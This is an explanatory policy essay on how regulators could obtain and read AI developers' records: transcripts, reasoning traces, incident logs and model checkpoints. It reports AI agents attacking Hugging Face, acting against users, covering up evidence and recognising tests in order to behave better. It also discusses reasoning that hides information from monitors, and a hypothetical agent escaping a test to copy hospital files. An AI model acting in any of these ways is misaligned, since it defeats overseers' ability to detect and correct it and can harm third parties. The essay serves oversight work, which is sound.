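Complete and genuine logs are of little use if nobody can find the important parts. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) accept that reading every transcript is impractical. They recommend reading some in full, including failures, very long runs and suspiciously quick successes, and using AI models to search the rest. The group includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR.

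Keyword searches are cheap but crude. In one example, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of a model's refusals because they were worded differently. AI models are better at recognising meaning, but they sometimes overlook passages in the middle of a long transcript, report things that aren't there, favour text from similar models, or start doing the task they are supposed to be grading.

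Dubois and colleagues suggest making the AI cite the relevant lines and comparing its answers with human judgements. Human reviewers should also read transcripts that the AI did not flag, to find out what it misses. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), AI models often flagged transcripts that human graders later cleared. These false alarms waste staff time, but missing an incident is usually a more serious mistake for a regulator.

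Human checks are still needed when a second AI model is used. *Transect* (2026), a paper on a tool for navigating very long transcripts, cautions that agreement between judgements doesn't make them correct. AI readers can also be right about what happened but overconfident about the evidence. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, AI readers overestimated the share of citations that had independent support by 18 to 55 percentage points. Investigators should therefore look up each passage that an AI cites and find out who or what wrote it.

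### Recorded reasoning

A genuine transcript can still mislead a regulator about why a model acted. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. It may need to write text to do a calculation that the text doesn't describe. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three. To check for hidden information, researchers can reword the reasoning and see whether the model performs worse, which would suggest that the exact wording mattered.

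Models' written reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, which can also do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind said its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor than earlier ones, though the company considered the model's written reasoning legible and informative.

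The commands an agent ran and their results are usually better evidence of what it did than its written reasoning is of why it did it. If an agent writes that it is about to break a rule and then breaks it, the regulator has good evidence that it recognised the rule. But the regulator can't conclude that an agent broke a rule by mistake just because it wrote nothing like this.

Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw reasoning instead of a summary. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their logs because it may contain private or commercially sensitive information and varies between models. That would be a serious loss for a regulator. Without the reasoning, the investigators at OpenAI would have struggled to discover why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

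### Personal data in user logs

People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their work, so logs of ordinary use are much more sensitive than most test transcripts. A company may also have to erase a user's data on request, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

The company can avoid this by storing the text separately in encrypted form and keeping only its hash in the log. When it has to erase the text, it makes the encrypted copy unreadable, and the chain still verifies. *aiAuthZ* also records each erasure in the log. A regulator can then see that a conversation took place and that the company erased it, but can't recover the text. So if a conversation may be evidence, the regulator has to ask the company to preserve it before the scheduled erasure.

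Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key. A company could open three conversations out of a thousand for an investigator and keep the other 997 private. The times and tool names remain readable, so the investigator can use them to choose which three to open.

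## What access should an AI regulator have?

Even when a company's records are complete and genuine, someone has to decide who may see them, when, and whether the company can refuse. The main proposals for overseeing AI developers differ widely on these questions.

Peter Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should supervise frontier AI developers much as they supervise banks. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would test models before release. Later that month, METR set out the access that outside researchers would need after a serious incident. Others want a public investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines several of these ideas.

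| Proposal | What it would open | Who would look | When | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous supervision | Internal documents, meetings and staff | Government supervisors | All year | Supervisors could delay a release or revoke a licence |
| METR's list | Models, transcripts, staff and training data | Independent researchers | After a serious incident | None, unless a law adds it |
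| Accident board | Evidence about the accident | Government investigators | After an accident | The board could compel evidence but only recommend changes |
| Hassabis's standards body | Models | An industry-funded body | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the United States |
| ARI's blueprint | Models, safety practices and research records | Government examiners, perhaps later with private auditors | On a schedule and after warnings | Penalties and emergency orders |

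### When should a regulator look?

Wills wants supervisors who could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at every level without first suspecting an offence. They could also decide for themselves how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a release. A law would forbid developers to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submitted to this supervision.

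Supporters have since developed this into "dedicated continuous supervision", in which a permanent team follows a single company. The team would read frequent standard reports and examine a few subjects in depth. Because most AI records are digital, it would not need an office at the company, except perhaps when examining a model's parameters.

Supporters of supervision argue that advanced AI resembles nuclear power and large banks, because accidents could do great damage, companies are hard to understand, conditions can change between scheduled inspections, and there are few companies to watch. But nuclear engineers have an accepted way to estimate the risk of damage to a reactor's core, and AI has no agreed equivalent. Supporters see this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. The lack of an agreed method also makes it harder for a company to show that a supervisor has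 made a mistake.

Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind his post, that governments should supervise an industry only if no other kind of regulation would work and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks advanced AI meets this test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That approach would suit supervision because a company's safety decisions often affect several models.

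According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants researchers to be able to run every model involved after an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR published this proposal on 28 July, the day before its staff first visited OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them much less access than METR had proposed.

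METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to track all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, which could take weeks or months. But if companies decide which incidents are the worst, they can avoid an in-depth investigation by classifying an incident as less serious.

An accident board could make that choice itself. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, arguing that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI limited this one. The NTSB can subpoena evidence. Manufacturers contribute engineers to its fact-finding but take no part in its analysis. The NTSB can't fine anyone, and its reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so staff have less to fear from helping it.

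The board's weakness is that it normally has to wait for an accident. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) describes how lawmakers struggle with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. An AI accident board would need the right to investigate these incidents even if nobody had died.

Hassabis proposes that developers submit models to a new body before release, to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this body with FINRA, which polices American brokers under government oversight. However, tests before release miss models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI says it never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so the body might never have seen it. Nguyen and colleagues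 want developers to commit to several years of funding and access, including to internal models.

ARI's blueprint covers internal models from the start. It applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government staff would test the models and might find that one had passed a danger threshold without the developer responding. A team like the Federal Reserve's bank supervisors would examine safety practices and might find that a developer never ran a test it had promised. An incident report or a whistleblower could prompt a further examination.

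Developers would also file confidential quarterly figures on how much of their research AI does, including the share of computing power that AI uses for autonomous research and the share of AI's work that people check. They would report major changes within four business days. Developers would still be reporting on themselves, but examiners could compare their reports with records they had to keep.

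### Why querying a model may not be enough

The simplest way to examine a model is to send it prompts and read the answers. Researchers call this black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more.

An auditor who can only test prompts may miss rare faults, because nobody can try every prompt. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in ten million, an auditor who sends 100,000 random prompts has about a 1 percent chance of finding the fault. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the answer and use this to search for a dangerous prompt. The auditor can also alter values inside the model as it runs, which may expose faults that are hard to trigger with text.

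Some questions are difficult to answer without access to a model's internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might change its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With prompts alone, an auditor can only look for signs of this in the answers, but access to the internals lets the auditor test whether the model represents the user's politics. If the test finds no such representation, that is stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way. The researchers acknowledge that the methods for reading these representations are imperfect, so a failure to find one would not be proof.

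They also want auditors to have code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can test other things. They warn that a poor audit can do harm, because the public may trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, trust queries more. They consider query access the minimum that every auditor needs, and think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Two models trained on the same data can behave differently, so studying the data can't establish what either will do, whereas a finished model's answers are direct evidence of its behavior. Queries also reveal fewer trade secrets, and auditors can use the same test on models with different designs.

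Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Their weakest claim is that query results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That may hold for a simple program that ranks job applicants, but not for a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves better, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

The experiments by Goyal and colleagues support a middle position, since deeper access was decisive for some checks but mattered less for others. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes matching the level of access to the model. Queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update, while a model with much greater capabilities might require full access to its internals. But evaluators often get less than they need. For example, Apollo Research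 and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These levels suit testing before release, but a small update can also cause a serious incident. An investigator should choose access based on the claim they need to check.

### Matching the access to the question

Suppose an AI agent leaves a developer's test environment and copies files from a hospital's server. The developer tells the regulator that the agent misunderstood its instructions, that staff stopped it as soon as they knew, and that new training has solved the problem. The regulator needs different evidence for each claim.

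To find out whether the agent misunderstood, the regulator needs the evaluation transcript, including the instructions and any recorded reasoning, but it doesn't need to run the model. It should choose the transcripts itself from a complete list of runs, and read a random sample of others from the same test in case agents escaped earlier without anyone noticing.

The regulator may also want to know how often the model behaved this way in training. METR suggests having AI models search the training data for similar incidents. The developer could run the regulator's search on its own computers and hand over only the counts and relevant passages.

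Transcripts can contain working attack code, personal information and secret test questions. Officials should read them on a secure system that records who opened each file, and only those who need the attack code should see it. The developer also has to protect the records from its own models. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

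The regulator can check the developer's second claim, that staff acted promptly, without access to the model. The regulator needs the incident records, meaning the alerts, tickets and messages from the first warning to the developer's report. It should also interview whoever decided to continue or stop the test.

The regulator should first order the company to preserve these records, because the company may routinely delete messages. The regulator can limit its demand to the relevant people and dates, and have a separate team remove legally privileged material and private conversations. Employees need legal protection against retaliation and a way to speak to the regulator without their managers present. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, a general assurance that staff may talk to outsiders is unlikely to be enough.

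To check whether the new training worked, the regulator needs to run the model checkpoints from before and after it. At a minimum, it needs to be able to query both in the original test, with the same tools and instructions. If the old model copies the files in 60 of 200 runs and the new one in only two, the training seems to have helped. But if the new model copies the files in 45 runs when the regulator replaces the hospital with a bank, the training may have reduced copying only when the test involves a hospital.

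The regulator can get both results without seeing the parameters. It would have more reason to look inside the model if it suspected that the new version recognised the test. To find the cause, it could run checkpoints from several stages of training and see when the behaviour became common. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to study their effect. That could mean retraining the model, so a regulator should probably ask for it only after the worst incidents.

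It is usually safest for the regulator to run the checkpoints on the developer's computers, disconnected from the internet. The developer must keep the checkpoints, and the keys to any encrypted ones, until the investigation ends. Encrypting a model after an incident, as OpenAI did, may be a sensible precaution, but a regulator would need a way to decrypt it.

### Theft and trade secrets

Anyone who steals a model's parameters has the model itself. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen a key for using public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

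These risks are a strong argument against keeping copies of every model in a government building, but a weaker one against testing at the company. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work in a secure room there, or run tests through a connection that doesn't let them copy the parameters. Auditors could also develop a test on a mock model before the developer runs it on the real one. The researchers think such measures could reduce the risk to a level that developers already accept.

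They also acknowledge that nobody has fully worked out how to do this. An auditor might be able to reconstruct a model's parameters from some measurements of its internals, so developers would need a way to challenge a request and have a third party settle the dispute.

Trade secrets pose a similar problem, but a regulator can read a secret without publishing it. Developers also try to recruit each other's researchers, and Casper and colleagues think those researchers may carry more knowledge to competitors than auditors would. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable secret. A regulator can find out what an agent did without examining that procedure, but may need to examine it to learn why the model behaved that way. The trade-secret objection is therefore strongest against the deep investigations that METR proposes.

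### Skill, cost and capture

Officials with full access may not understand what they find, as happened at Davis-Besse. AI companies pay much more than governments do, but Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract some experts. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

A small team can be useful. In 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour, and METR says they found several new vulnerabilities. But they were specialists, and their success doesn't show that a government could recruit people like them.

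The cost of the staff seems manageable. To cover six AI developers with teams of 15 to 20 people, like the Federal Reserve's at the largest banks, a regulator would need 90 to 120 people. Even if each person cost $500,000, including equipment and overheads, the total would be $45 million to $60 million a year. By comparison, METR, a non-profit, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. The developers might face a larger cost, because their engineers would have to prepare data and answer questions, and an important release might be delayed.

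Continuous supervision also risks capture. ARI would rotate examiners and restrict moves between the regulator and the companies. Supervisors could also examine the same question, such as how quickly staff investigate alerts, at every developer at once. A team that had grown too close to one company would then have to explain why it accepted practices that other teams rejected. A regulator with legal powers would be freer than METR to make such comparisons.

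### Would companies keep fewer records?

A developer that expects to hand over its records may keep fewer of them. Engineers could discuss a warning in person instead of opening a ticket, and the company could delete transcripts after a week. The regulator and the company's own safety staff might then have less information than before.

Developers can't stop recording altogether, because they need transcripts to find faults and improve their models. They can more easily do without written messages between staff. Finance companies forbid employees to discuss business on personal messaging apps, partly so that supervisors can see the messages, but traders can still talk in person.

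ARI would penalise developers for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. It would also protect developers that corrected their own mistakes in good faith. Keeping a damaging log would therefore often be safer for a company than having no log. But a company with something serious to hide would still have a reason not to record it, because the log might reveal that the company had broken a safety rule, and ARI would not protect the company from lawsuits.

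The regulator could reduce the problem by specifying which records every developer must keep. It could then penalise a company for a missing alert or transcript without proving what the record contained. This would work much less well for conversations that nobody was required to record.

### Would private auditors or lawsuits work better?

Private auditors may find it easier than governments to hire experts and change their methods. Their main weakness, which the Gujarat experiment exposed, is that the company they audit often chooses and pays them. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

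ARI would introduce private auditors gradually. At first, the government would carry out all the examinations. Once enough qualified auditors existed for a particular risk, an auditor chosen by the developer would examine the company alongside the government. Later, a second auditor, assigned by the government, could take over much of the government's part. Developers' fees would go through a central fund. A marked difference between two auditors' results would prompt a review, which could expose an auditor that won clients by being lenient.

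ARI would never let private auditors decide whether the safety standards themselves were good enough, and it would always have the government conduct some examinations. It expects the government to need help eventually because there will be too much work, not because government staff lack the skill. That seems optimistic, given how hard it may be to recruit skilled staff.

Other critics would rely on lawsuits. A developer that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and officials don't have to decide in advance what is safe. Courts can also order companies to produce records, but a company may say it can't find them, as Tesla did in the Benavides case.

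Lawsuits also work poorly if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can expect to lose at most $5 billion, because it would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. And a dangerous experiment that injures nobody may not lead to a lawsuit. Liability can still encourage care alongside regulation, and passing an ARI examination would not give developers immunity.

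### How much power should officials have?

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Researchers could plant faults in several models and compare how many of the faults auditors find through queries, through access to the models' internals, and through company documents. A government could count tickets and log entries before and after a new law to find out whether companies were recording less. It may have to try hiring skilled examiners to learn whether it can recruit and keep them.

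Evidence can't determine who should bear the risk when a model's safety is uncertain. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test. The test's starting assumption works like a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. A regulator could presume that a model is safe until tests show otherwise, or unsafe until the developer proves it safe.

Suppose a rule allows a model to help with at most 1 percent of harmful requests. The regulator tests the model on 500 such requests and accepts at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly overturning its presumption. If it presumes that the model complies, it can find a violation only if the model helps with ten or more. If it presumes that the model breaks the rule, the developer can clear the model only if the model helps with one or none. For any result from two to nine, the presumption stands and the side with the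 burden of proof loses. More tests would narrow that range, but a government would still have to choose the presumption.

People who agree about a model's dangers may still disagree about how much emergency power officials should have. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could order a developer to stop immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Wills would give supervisors wider discretion, though he acknowledges that they might act arbitrarily or block useful inventions.

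A government can give a regulator access to records without giving it the power to stop a model. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can demand evidence about a plane crash but can't ground an airliner. Someone who doesn't trust officials to issue emergency orders could still support giving investigators the transcripts, incident records and checkpoints.
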